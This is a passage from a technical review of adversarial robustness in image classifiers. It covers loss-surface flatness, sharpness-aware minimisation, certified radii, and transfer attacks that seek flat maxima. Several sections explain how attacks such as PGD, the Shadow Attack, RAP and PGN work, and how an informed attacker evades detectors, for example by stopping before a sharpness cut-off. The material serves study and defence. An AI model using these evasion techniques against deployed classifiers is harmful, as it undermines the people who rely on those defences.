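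The two attacks differ in budget and number of steps, so the sweep can't show which change brought the flat regions back. The budget is the more likely cause, because further steps usually add little to the loss once a PGD attack has used its budget. Running 50 steps at 12/255 would settle which one is responsible.

### Whether 24/255 is still a small change

A budget of 24/255 is three times both the usual budget for CIFAR-10 and the largest training budget in the sweep. In an even grey area with a brightness of 128, it lets an attack change neighbouring pixels to 104 and 152, a difference of almost a fifth of the full range. Most people would notice such a pattern in a patch of sky.

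Small budgets keep changes hard to see and help ensure that the true label stays the same. Walter and colleagues assume an unchanged label in their definition of an adversarial example. A person could probably still name the object in most images after a change of 24/255, but they don't report checking this. The assumption is also less safe for a robust network than for an ordinary one. Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on patterns that a small change can reverse, so an attack has to alter larger features, which are more likely to matter to people too.

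κ doesn't depend on the true label, so the flat region exists whether or not the attacked image still shows its original object. If it does, the flat region means that the network is confidently wrong, but if the attack has made the image ambiguous, the network's prediction there may be defensible.

Flat regions at 24/255 aren't evidence against the robustness that adversarial training is meant to provide, because a network trained at 8/255 wasn't trained on attacks three times as large. Under the weaker attack, which is closer to the training budget, the most strongly trained networks made few errors confident enough to lower the mean sharpness.

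### Why a more robust network can look no flatter

The same is true at clean images for the adversarially trained ResNet-18 described earlier, which had wider basins than the ordinary network but slightly more last-layer curvature. Walter and colleagues report that its basins were wider by a factor of 20, but this is best read as a rough scale, because the attack on the robust network took steps ten times as long. A basin lasting the same number of steps in both networks would therefore be ten times as wide in the robust one, and only basins lasting for the whole of both attacks would differ by a factor of 20.

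The group reports a Hessian trace of 0.6 "for clean" and 1.0 "for adversarial". These labels could mean clean and attacked images, but the group attributes the difference to lower confidence after adversarial training, which better fits a comparison of a standard network with an adversarially trained one. A small difference in confidence would be enough to produce this gap. With two classes and features of equal size, a fall from 0.97 to 0.95 raises the trace by about 60%.

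The distance to the decision boundary is roughly the logit gap divided by how fast that gap shrinks as the image changes. Last-layer sharpness reflects only the gap, because confidence, and therefore κ, doesn't depend on how fast the gap shrinks. The table compares two invented two-class networks with equal weight and feature sizes.

| | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
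| Lead of the true class, in logits | 7 | 3 |
| Loss of lead per unit of image distance | 70 | 3 |
| Distance to the decision boundary | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Confidence | 0.999 | 0.953 |
| Confidence factor in κ | 0.0018 | 0.090 |

The second network is about 50 times as sharp at this image but ten times as hard to fool.

Adversarial training lowers confidence because confident errors add a lot to the loss. Suppose a two-class network can classify at most 70% of the attacked training images correctly. Its average loss is 0.61 if its confidence on all of them is 0.7, but 1.39 if its confidence is 0.99, because each error then has a loss of 4.6. Training therefore favours smaller logits, which leave the clean images closer to the ridge.

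Walter and colleagues describe the effect geometrically, saying that adversarial training "bulges the area around the samples". On both this description and the confidence account, a network can become sharper at its clean images while its decision boundary moves away from them.

### Flat minima of the robust loss

Another group of studies compares adversarially trained networks to find which resist attacks best. The main difficulty is robust overfitting, where after a certain point in training the robust loss keeps falling on the training images but rises on test images. Wu, Xia and Wang proposed a remedy in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020). During training, their method perturbs both the images and the weights to raise the robust loss, so that the network learns to keep this loss low in a neighbourhood of its weights.

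Wu and colleagues judged the resulting flatness from plots of the loss surface, whereas Stutz and colleagues measured flatness numerically in two ways. For the average-case measure, they moved each layer's weights in a random direction by up to half the weights' norm, attacked the images again, and recorded how much the robust loss rose, averaging over ten random moves per batch of images. For the worst-case measure, they searched for the most damaging weight change within a much smaller radius, 0.075% of each layer's norm.

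Across adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, average-case flatness had a correlation of 0.85 with the robust loss on test images, and flatter networks had lower loss. The correlation for worst-case flatness was 0.54. For average-case flatness measured on clean images instead of attacked ones, it was 0.27.

The flatness measure is the robust loss after moving the weights minus the robust loss before. Subtracting the earlier loss would on its own lower the correlation, so it doesn't explain why the correlation is high. Logit size is a more plausible confounder. A network with larger logits has a higher loss on every image whose prediction an attack has flipped, and its loss also changes more when its weights move. Making the radii proportional to the weights doesn't remove this effect.

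Their results for individual methods provide a partial check, because robust error doesn't depend on logit size. In the table, a lower flatness value means a flatter surface, and the errors are measured under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. Early stopping keeps the version of the network that resisted attacks best during training.

| Method added to adversarial training | Average-case flatness | Robust error, end of training | Robust error, early stopping |
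|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.21 | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 0.35 | 54.3% | 53.6% |
| Entropy-SGD, which seeks wide valleys | 0.28 | 58.6% | 56.9% |
| Label smoothing | 0.65 | 61.2% | 54.0% |
| SiLU, a smooth activation function | 1.71 | 60.0% | 53.7% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 48.9% | 48.9% |

At the end of training, adversarial weight perturbation lowers the robust error by 8.5 percentage points. With early stopping, its advantage is only 1.0 point, so most of the benefit comes from preventing robust overfitting. Entropy-SGD gives the flattest network in the table but has a higher error than plain adversarial training when both stop early. Label smoothing nearly halves the flatness value but lowers the final error by only 1.6 points, as expected if it mainly reduces confidence.

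Flatness of the robust loss is therefore a good sign that a network hasn't overfitted to the attacks used in training, but a weaker guide to which method's best network is most robust. Stutz and colleagues also followed single training runs and found that flatness decreased as the robust loss on test images rose. Early stopping produced flatter, more robust networks. Pre-trained networks from the public collection RobustBench, which also used early stopping, fitted the same pattern.

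The group's largest Hessian eigenvalue was much less informative. It tracked overfitting within one run but did not correlate with robustness across networks. Doubling the convolutional weights lowered the eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505, and halving them raised it to 7,936, although the predictions stayed roughly the same.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation without adversarial examples

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, looks for flat regions of the ordinary loss. At each step, it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. It never uses an attacked image. If flat weights alone make a network robust, a network trained with SAM should be robust.

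Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* that SAM networks resist weak attacks better than ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, under a PGD attack that could change each pixel value by up to 1/255, an ordinary network had 37.9% accuracy and a SAM network (ρ = 0.4) had 56.4%. Their accuracy on clean images was almost the same, at 94.5% and 94.7%. An adversarially trained network had 81.8% accuracy under this attack, but only 84.5% on clean images.

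The next table gives their results on CIFAR-100 for AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 32/255, or about 0.125. A standard budget of 8/255 per pixel value allows changes up to 14 times as large in L2 norm.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (stochastic gradient descent) | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 77.8% | 30.1% |
| Adversarial, L2 budget 16/255 | 74.3% | 57.9% |
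| Adversarial, 1/255 per pixel value | 72.1% | 58.6% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 per pixel value | 58.3% | 52.4% |

Zhang and colleagues lead with a rise from 3.4% to 25.4%, but the 3.4% is for a network trained with the optimiser Adam. Compared with stochastic gradient descent, the rise at the same ρ is from 11.4% to 25.4%. That gain is still large, and gradient masking is unlikely to explain it, because AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients.

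SAM has been suggested as a substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy matters more than robustness, but a comparison with adversarial training at small budgets weakens this suggestion. Adversarial training at an L2 budget of 16/255 lowers clean accuracy by 4.4 points relative to SAM at ρ = 0.4 and more than doubles accuracy under attack. Still, SAM doesn't reduce clean accuracy, and it needs far less computation than training with a ten-step attack.

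The gain also varies with the architecture. On CIFAR-10, SAM raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.7% to 43.6% on a small residual network, but only from 39.6% to 42.0% on a wide one and from 21.3% to 24.2% on the vision transformer DeiT. The 43.6% matches the small network's result at ρ = 0.1, the weakest setting, so a larger ρ might have helped the other two more. The paper gives both 47.8% and 57.8% for the small network at ρ = 0.3. The higher figure is probably a misprint, because the lower one is closer to the results at neighbouring settings, 48.1% and 51.8%.

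SAM's advantage shrinks quickly as attacks get stronger. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023), an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, also tested CIFAR-100 networks against changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value. Accuracy under this attack was 1.7% with ordinary training, at most 6.5% with SAM, and between 31.4% and 52.0% with adversarial training, depending on the perturbation budget used in training. At 8/255, a SAM network would probably keep almost no accuracy.

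Zhang and colleagues explain the gain through the features that a network learns. In their simplified model, one strong feature matches the label with probability p, and a small perturbation can't reverse it. Each of n weak features has an average of only η in the direction of the label, so a perturbation can easily reverse them. For a linear classifier, let W be the weight on the strong feature divided by the total weight on the weak ones. Ordinary training gives

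W = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2nη).

Adversarial training with a budget ε smaller than η replaces η with η − ε, because the attack reduces the weak signal by ε. SAM with a small radius ρ multiplies W by about 1 + 2ρ²/3. If η is 0.1, an adversarial budget of 0.05 doubles W, while SAM with ρ = 0.4 raises it by 11%. Both methods shift weight towards the feature that is harder to attack, but SAM does so less directly.

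Under this explanation, SAM's weight perturbations may change what the network learns even if the final network doesn't lie in a flat region. Attributing the gain to flatness would require showing that the SAM networks are flatter, and the evidence on this is mixed.

### Sharper networks that do better

SAM was among the methods that often led to sharper minima in the study by Mason-Williams and colleagues mentioned earlier. They trained ResNet, VGG and vision-transformer networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with ten random seeds for each setting. For each seed, the regularised and unregularised networks started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order, so the extra sharpness is unlikely to come from chance differences in the starting weights.

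One sharpness measure was the Fisher–Rao norm, which combines the weights with the gradients of the loss. Networks trained with weight decay, data augmentation or SAM were often sharper, but also better calibrated and more robust.

"Robustness" here means accuracy on images with common corruptions such as impulse noise, JPEG compression and altered contrast. Mason-Williams and colleagues state that these tests measure average-case rather than worst-case adversarial robustness. A corruption doesn't depend on the network, whereas an attacker chooses the change that most damages that network's accuracy. One kind of robustness can rise while the other falls. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, SAM at ρ = 0.3 improved CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack but lowered average accuracy over nine corruptions from 34.9% to 32.6%. The corruption test used 1,000 images at one severity level, so this small fall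 needs confirmation.

The regularised networks' better calibration may explain why they looked sharper. Unregularised networks tend to become overconfident, which flattens the loss surface in the last layer. Granziol's experiment with weight penalties, described earlier, also found greater sharpness together with slightly higher accuracy. Mason-Williams and colleagues offer another explanation, that a sharper minimum reflects a more complex function. Both explanations could be true, and comparing the networks at equal confidence would show how much of the difference in sharpness is left for complexity to explain.

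Their experiment with a smaller problem is more directly relevant to attacks. They trained networks to separate points on an inner circle from points on an outer one, then moved the circles closer together. Every network classified all test points correctly, but sharpness increased as the gap narrowed, as measured by both relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm. They conclude that sharpness can reflect a tight decision boundary without any memorisation.

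In the same experiment, sharpness and vulnerability rise together. If the inner circle's radius is half the outer circle's, a boundary midway between them is a quarter of the outer radius from each class. If the inner radius is nine tenths of the outer radius, that distance falls to a twentieth. The sharper networks are therefore necessarily easier to attack, although their test accuracy is perfect. However, the data cause both changes, not the training method, so the experiment doesn't imply that flattening a given network would move its boundary.

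### Lowering curvature in the input

An attack changes the input image, so one can also train a model to have low loss curvature with respect to the input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adversarial training greatly reduces this curvature, and then tried to get the same effect without adversarial examples. Their regulariser penalises the difference between the loss gradient at a clean image and the gradient a short distance away, in a direction where curvature is likely to be high. They report robustness comparable to that from adversarial training.

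This is stronger evidence that flatness causes robustness than any result from weight space, because training lowers the curvature directly and robustness then improves. The size of the improvement still depends on the slope. If the loss must rise by 1 for an attack to succeed, the paper's formula gives the smallest successful change. With a slope of 1, lowering the curvature from 100 to 1 increases that distance from 0.13 to 0.73. With a slope of 10, the same reduction increases it only from 0.07 to 0.10. A curvature penalty therefore works well only if the slope is also moderate, which ordinary training tends to produce at correctly classified images.

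Work from 2026 continues to examine the loss in both input space and weight space. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* studies the loss as a function of the input. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* varies the curvature of the activation function and measures the effect on the loss surface in the weights, so it isn't a direct successor to input regularisation.

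Its simplest activation function is

f(x) = (1/a) · ln(1 + e^(ax)),

a smooth version of ReLU. The second derivative peaks at a/4, so a larger a means a sharper bend, and the function approaches ReLU as a grows. Two related families have peaks at a/2 and a. The study trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three forms of adversarial training and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255. Robust accuracy was highest when the peak second derivative lay between 4 and 10, and fell on either side. On CIFAR-10 with one training method, the three families gave nearly the same curve for peaks below 15, which suggests that the strength of the bend matters more than the exact shape of the function.

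Curvature in the weights, measured as the root mean square of the Hessian's diagonal entries, was lowest in the same range. Above that range, the extra chain-rule term for smooth activation functions offers a reason for the link, because it contains the slope of the loss, which is large when attacks keep producing errors during training. Below the range, the study attributes the loss of robustness to activation functions that are too close to linear, which limits what the network can represent.

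The agreement between the two optima doesn't show that flatter weights cause the robustness, because changing the activation function also changes what the network can learn. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences within the range from 4 to 10 may be noise.

### Which results conflict

Walter and colleagues describe the literature as contradictory. They cite Wu and colleagues and Stutz and colleagues for the claim that adversarial training leads to a flatter loss surface in the weights, but they summarise a 2023 study by Kanai and colleagues as showing that smoothness in the input makes the surface in the weights less flat.

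Much of this contradiction comes from comparing different sets of networks. Stutz and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with one another and found that the flatter ones had a lower robust loss. They didn't show that adversarial training makes a network flatter than ordinary training does. Adversarial training could make all networks sharper, which would fit the sweep of training budgets, while the flattest adversarially trained networks remain the most robust, which would fit the correlation of 0.85.

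Stutz and colleagues and Mason-Williams and colleagues appear to disagree mostly because they measured different things. Stutz and colleagues measured the flatness of the loss on attacked images and tested against attacks, while Mason-Williams and colleagues measured flatness on clean images and tested against corruptions. Clean flatness correlates only weakly with robust loss (0.27), which indicates that results from one setting need not carry over to the other, even within the same set of networks.

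Studies disagree more seriously about whether SAM produces flatter networks. Morosini and colleagues found that it kept the largest curvature lower than standard training did, whereas Mason-Williams and colleagues often found sharper minima. The first study used small networks with two hidden layers and measured curvature in only one direction of the Hessian. The second used much larger networks, and the relative flatness measure covers only the last layer, where confidence has a strong influence. SAM could therefore reduce curvature in most layers and still raise κ by making predictions less confident, but neither study tests this.

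Researchers also disagree about which directions in weight space matter. According to Stutz and colleagues, Wu and colleagues showed that flatness in random directions isn't enough to improve robustness and that training must target the worst directions. But in Stutz and colleagues' own comparison, flatness in random directions correlated more strongly with robustness than flatness in the worst directions. Part of the difference may be measurement noise, since retraining the baseline network changed its worst-case value from 6.49 to 5.1. Despite the stronger correlation, flatness in random directions isn't sufficient for robustness. The Entropy-SGD network was the flattest in the table above by this measure, but plain adversarial training with early stopping produced a more robust one.

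## How far misclassification persists around an adversarial example

Walter and colleagues measured sharpness only at single points, although the name "uncanny valley" suggests a region. In 2024, they inferred that the vicinity of an adversarial example in a flat region is "filled with similar adversarial examples". Their second paper places such examples in "large, flat regions". Neither paper tests how far the wrong label extends, and a low κ at single images can't establish this.

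Researchers can measure how far misclassification persists around an adversarial image by adding random noise to it and counting how many noisy copies keep the wrong label. They can also search for the nearest image with a different label, or prove that no such image exists within some radius.

### A lower bound on the radius

Suppose that the wrong class leads every other class by at least M logits, and that the gap between any two logits changes by at most K per unit of distance in the image. K is a Lipschitz constant. The label can't change until the whole lead is gone, so every image closer than

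M / K

gets the same wrong label. With a lead of 20 and K = 100, the radius is 0.2. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image, moves each of them by about 0.9/255.

Multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant changes κ but not this radius, because M and K scale by the same factor. But K is as hard to find as the Lipschitz constant in the earlier bounds, and a cautious estimate of K may give a radius far smaller than the true one.

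If the model misclassifies every image in a ball around an adversarial example, that ball cannot contain the clean image or any other image the model classifies correctly. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR, the clean image is at most 1.74 away in L2 distance, so the ball's radius must be below 1.74. The misclassified region may extend further in some directions, but not in all of them.

### What random noise can show

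Noise tests are easy to misread because a label that survives strong random noise can still be changed by a small step in the right direction. Suppose the decision boundary is a flat plane at distance d, and the noise has a standard deviation of d/2 in every pixel value. Only 2.3% of the noisy copies cross the boundary, although the total length of the noise in a CIFAR image is about 28d. The noise is spread over thousands of directions, so it moves the image very little toward the boundary.

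Tabacof and Valle (2015) ran an early test of this kind in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*. Their attack searches for the smallest change that causes misclassification, so the resulting images lie just past the decision boundary. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers: logistic regression and a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, and OverFeat, an ImageNet network. At each noise level, they classified 100 noisy copies of every adversarial image and of its original.

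Removing the wrong label completely took considerably stronger noise than the change that had produced it, especially on OverFeat. The paper concludes that adversarial images are not isolated points. The original images were much more stable than the adversarial ones.

A flat boundary would produce this difference. If the noise added to a 784-pixel digit is as long as the adversarial change, the original is 28 standard deviations of the noise from the boundary (the square root of 784), so practically no noisy copy crosses it. The adversarial image lies almost on the boundary, so about half its noisy copies cross back to the correct class. Logistic regression, whose boundaries are flat, behaved roughly like this. Weak noise returned more of its adversarial images to the correct class than it did for the convolutional network, but strong noise returned fewer.

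With OverFeat, by contrast, the noisy copies of almost every image either all kept their label or all changed it. Curvature in the boundary could explain this, because its effects add up over 146,523 pixel values and come out nearly the same for every copy.

### Attacks that run on past the boundary

Tabacof and Valle's attack stops at the boundary, where last-layer sharpness is high, so we can learn little about the flat region from their images. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) studied images from a PGD attack, which continues past the boundary. The attack took 20 steps with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, close to the set-up of Walter and colleagues.

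On the straight line from a clean image to its attacked version, the predicted label changed 43% of the way along on average, so the attack went well past the boundary. But the average distance to the nearest boundary was only 0.37 at the attacked images, compared with 0.27 at the clean ones. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a well-chosen change of about 1.7/255 per pixel value would typically remove the wrong label, though the new label might also be wrong. Roth and colleagues found these distances with DeepFool, an attack that searches for the shortest path across a boundary, so the true distances may be smaller.

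They then added noise to the attacked images. The noise predictably weakened the wrong label in favor of the true class, whose probability rose faster than that of any other competing class. But the true class generally didn't overtake the wrong one, so the wrong label persisted under moderate noise. They describe the adversarial example as sitting in a cone-shaped region, statistically surrounded by the true class.

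Roth and colleagues didn't measure sharpness, but judging by the curves of Walter and colleagues, most of Roth's attacked images probably had very low last-layer sharpness. If so, the loss surface can be nearly flat in the weights at an attacked image even when the decision boundary is only slightly further from that image than from a clean one. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have measured both sharpness and distance to the boundary on the same attacked images.

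An attacker can also aim for a larger misclassified region. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) ran two attacks against a ResNet-101 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One was optimised only to produce a wrong label. The other also minimised the average change in the model's probabilities when noise was added to the image. The researchers then counted how many steps a further attack needed to reach the boundary of a randomly chosen class.

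| Image | Change in probabilities under noise | Steps to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Small | Few |
| Attacked for a wrong label only | Large | Few |
| Attacked for a wrong label and stability under noise | Small | Many |

After about 100 steps, the noise-aware attack produced images as stable as clean ones. These images also moved away from the boundary. After 400 attack steps, the middle 40% of them and the middle 40% of clean images hardly overlapped in how many steps they needed to reach it. Large misclassified regions therefore exist, but an attack that seeks only a wrong label doesn't necessarily end in one.

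Yu and colleagues also chose an unusual target for the attack. They aimed for the clean image's probabilities with those of the true class and the wrong class swapped, rather than driving the wrong class's probability towards 1. They explain that a more extreme target would make the probabilities change more under noise, even though a more confident error might seem more stable. If noise returns an image to the boundary, the wrong class's probability drops further from 0.999 than from 0.8.

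### Certificates for the wrong label

A certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same label to every image within some radius. Randomised smoothing, one way to obtain certificates, replaces a network with a smoothed classifier that predicts the label most common among noisy copies of the image. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of the copies get the winning label, the certified L2 radius is

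σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. In practice, p is a cautious estimate from a finite sample of noisy copies.

This calculation doesn't depend on the true label. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, exploited this with the Shadow Attack, which picks a wrong class and changes the image to lower the average loss for that class over 400 noisy copies. The attack doesn't limit the length of the change, but it adds penalties that keep the change smooth and prevent strong shifts in colour, so the result can look natural even when many pixel values change a lot.

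The less restricted version of the attack found an adversarial example for every image on which the smoothed classifier gave a prediction. The table compares the average certified radii.

| Dataset | σ | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
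| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels received larger certified radii than the correct ones at every noise level. On ImageNet, this was true only at σ = 0.25, and only barely, although Ghiasi and colleagues claim it for all their settings. They tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes on ImageNet, so a full search might have found larger radii.

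These certificates correctly guarantee that the classifier gives every image within the radius the same label, and the clean image lies outside that radius. This is the strongest evidence that an adversarial example can lie inside a ball of uniformly misclassified images. But it applies to smoothed classifiers and to changes made without a fixed budget, so it doesn't show that ordinary PGD reaches such regions on an ordinary network.

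*Et Tu Certifications* (2023) also concludes that certificates can't distinguish clean inputs from adversarial ones, and adds that they can help an attacker. Its attack uses the certificates to find adversarial changes with a median size more than 10% smaller than that of comparable attacks.

### The shape of the boundary around clean images

A region can also be large because it extends in many directions. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured this for 100 CIFAR-10 test images in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each image, they looked for the shortest change that altered the label, then the shortest one at right angles to it, repeating this until they had 50 perpendicular directions. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two residual networks.

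The boundary stayed close in all these directions, and its distance grew slowly from one to the next. On an ordinary network, a change of L2 length 0.25 reduced accuracy to 1.9% along the first direction and 10.5% along the tenth. At length 0.5, accuracy was zero in each of the first ten directions. On an adversarially trained network, accuracy at length 0.5 was still 65.4% in the first direction and 87.2% in the tenth.

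The boundary also stayed close between these directions. Paiton and colleagues sampled random mixtures of them and found that the distance usually changed smoothly. They could report a distance only when the boundary lay within the range of valid pixel values. For ordinary networks, this may have been true of as few as 40% of the samples, so the directions with the most distant boundaries are the most likely to be missing.

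These results count against the idea that adversarial examples are rare, isolated points. But 50 directions are only 1.6% of the 3,072 available, so random noise can still miss the boundary almost every time. The measurements also start from clean images, so they show how many directions lead into misclassified regions but not how far those regions extend past the boundary.

The curvature of the decision boundary (the surface that separates two classes in pixel space, not the loss surface) gives a hint about the shape of the wrong-class region. In ordinary networks, the boundary close to clean images tended to bend away from the image. A wrong-class region with such a boundary bulges towards the clean image and has the true class on several sides. This fits Roth and colleagues' observation that noise pushes adversarial examples back towards the true class. Adversarial training moved the boundary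 farther from clean images and flattened it.

### Detecting attacks by their sharpness

If attacked images reliably lay in unusually flat regions, a defender could use flatness to recognise them. Walter and colleagues tried this with a cut-off on κ and got an accuracy of about 92%, but they call the result preliminary and don't report how many of the errors were missed attacks and how many were false alarms.

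That division matters because most inputs to a deployed classifier are clean. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images are attacked and that the detector is right about 92% of the attacked images and 92% of the clean ones. It catches 92 attacks but also flags 792 clean images, so only about one in ten flagged images is an attack. Clean images that the model classifies with very high confidence are the most likely to be flagged by mistake, because their κ is also low.

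An attacker who knows about the test poses a more serious problem. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods and showed that attacks designed for a particular detector could get past them. Yu and colleagues explain that this usually works because the attacker can add whatever the detector measures to the attack's objective and optimise both together. If part of the detector has no useful gradient, the attacker substitutes a simple approximation, and if the detector uses random numbers, the attacker averages over many draws.

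An attacker can avoid a cut-off on κ with even less effort. κ changes continuously with the image, and it is typically above the cut-off just past the decision boundary and below it at the end of a long attack. Somewhere in between is a misclassified image with the κ of a typical clean one, and the attacker only has to stop there. This image is also within the budget, because any image on the straight line between two permitted images is permitted.

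The swapped probabilities that Yu and colleagues used as a target would have a similar effect. If a clean image has probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, swapping the first two leaves the confidence factor in κ at 0.184. Only a change in the size of the features could then reveal the attack.

The noise test of Roth and colleagues is a much more accurate detector. On a wide residual network, it detected 99.1% of ordinary PGD images and wrongly flagged 0.2% of clean ones. When the attack averaged its loss over 100 noisy copies, detection fell to 71.4%, with 4.5% false alarms. Roth and colleagues still concluded that an informed attacker couldn't evade the test. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) soon reported a way to bypass it, and *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes another attack that exposed its flaws using PGD and a custom objective. According to that paper, the critics attributed the failure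 to the common misconception that a test built for certain adversarial examples will work for all of them.

Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) as Hard as Classifying Them* (2022) shows that a detector able to withstand every attack up to some perturbation size could, in principle, be turned into a classifier that is robust to smaller perturbations, although the conversion would take an impractical amount of computation. Claims to have solved detection therefore deserve about as much scepticism as claims to have solved robust classification.

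### Are long attacks easier to detect?

Walter and colleagues present their finding as a partial exception. They accept that an attacker can always strengthen an attack until a given defence fails, and they expect images in the flat region to escape most detectors based on a network's internal representations. But the longer an attack runs, the flatter the region it reaches, and κ is quick to compute. They therefore conclude, contrary to Tramèr, that stronger attacks "are in fact easier to detect".

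Some evidence supports this for attackers who don't know about the detector. Roth and colleagues weakened PGD attacks by randomly undoing part of the change to each image, and by reducing the budget. The weaker attacks fooled the network less often and were harder to detect. But the detection rate was almost constant from 10 to 1,000 attack steps, probably because the budget had stopped the attack from going much further.

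The disagreement with Tramèr is largely about what "stronger" means. Walter and colleagues call an attack stronger if it reaches a higher loss. Against a detector, however, the strongest attack is the one that causes a misclassification without being detected, and it doesn't need to keep raising the loss. Their argument therefore applies to attackers who run standard PGD to the end, but an attacker who knows about the cut-off can stop earlier.

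A sharpness test would be more useful if evading it made the attack fail another test. Yu and colleagues built a detector from two tests that conflict in this way. It rejects images whose predictions change too much under noise and images that are too many steps from a decision boundary. Their informed attacker had to pass both tests at once, and in the worst case the detector still caught 49% of the attacks while rejecting 20% of clean images. Earlier detectors caught none at that false-alarm rate. Walter and colleagues haven't tested κ together with a second, conflicting test.

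## Attacks that deliberately seek flat regions

Yu and colleagues showed with their noise-aware attack that an attacker can aim for a large misclassified region. One reason to do so is to make adversarial examples that transfer, meaning that a model they weren't made on misclassifies them too. An attacker often can't compute gradients on the target model, for example because it runs behind a commercial service, but can make an example on another model, called the surrogate, and try it on the target. If the example fails to transfer, the target isn't necessarily robust around that input, because a direct attack might still succeed.

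Since 2022, several groups have tried to improve transfer by steering attacks towards flat regions. They treat the loss for the true label as a function of the image, and mostly call a region flat if the loss or its slope changes little across nearby images.

### Why a flat peak might survive a change of model

An attack finds a point where the surrogate's loss is high, but the target's loss may be low there. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) argues that an image at a sharp optimum is sensitive to changes in the model's parameters. If neighbouring images also have a high loss, a small mismatch between the two models should weaken the attack less.

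Suppose the surrogate's loss is 10 − 50d at distance d from a sharp peak and 8 − 5d at distance d from a flat one. If the target has the same surface shifted by 0.1, its loss is 5 at the sharp peak's original position and 7.5 at the flat peak's, so the flat peak transfers better despite being lower on the surrogate. Height also matters, because a flat peak with a height of 4 would drop to 3.5 and transfer worse than the sharp one. The calculation assumes that the target's surface is a shifted copy of the surrogate's, which may not be true of two separately trained networks.

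*Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* supports the idea with an analogy to training. The image corresponds to the weights, the surrogate model to the training data, and the unseen target models to the test data. If weights at flat minima generalise better, adversarial examples in flat regions should transfer better.

The dispute over flat minima also applies to this analogy. The analogy is weaker still because standard generalisation bounds assume that training and test data come from the same distribution. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* that surrogate and target models generally do not come from the same distribution. For example, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer differ in architecture and training method even if they learned from the same images. Attacking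 one surrogate also resembles training on a single example, which one would expect to cause severe overfitting.

### Adding flatness to the objective

Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) looks for an image x′ within the budget whose worst neighbour still has a high loss:

maximise over x′: min over n of L(x′ + n, y),

where n is a second, limited change to the image. The attack repeatedly finds the n that lowers the loss most, then adjusts x′ to raise the loss at that weak point. This is the idea of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), applied to the image instead of the weights.

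The penalised gradient norm attack (PGN), from the 2023 paper on flat local maxima, subtracts a penalty for steepness:

L(x′, y) − λ · (largest ‖∇ₓL‖ near x′).

Finding the largest slope would take too long, so PGN samples nearby images at random. Computing the penalty's gradient would require second derivatives, which PGN approximates with the difference between two gradients. For each of 20 random neighbours, it takes a weighted average of the gradient there and the gradient a small step downhill. Each update uses the mean of these 20 results.

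In the paper, adding only the penalty to two ordinary iterative attacks on the ImageNet network Inception-v3 raised their average success on seven other models by 5.3 and 7.2 percentage points. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the penalty was the intended difference between the versions of each attack. But the full method also averages many gradients, which cancels details specific to one point and could improve transfer even if the final image were not in a flatter region.

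RAP and PGN aim at the worst case within a neighbourhood, while other attacks use an average. The two differ greatly in high dimensions. For example, a 299-by-299 colour image has about 268,000 pixel values. If the loss is locally linear, with a slope g spread evenly over those values, and each value may move by up to ξ, uniform random noise typically changes the loss by ξg/√3, but the worst choice lowers it by ξg√268,000, about 900 times as much.

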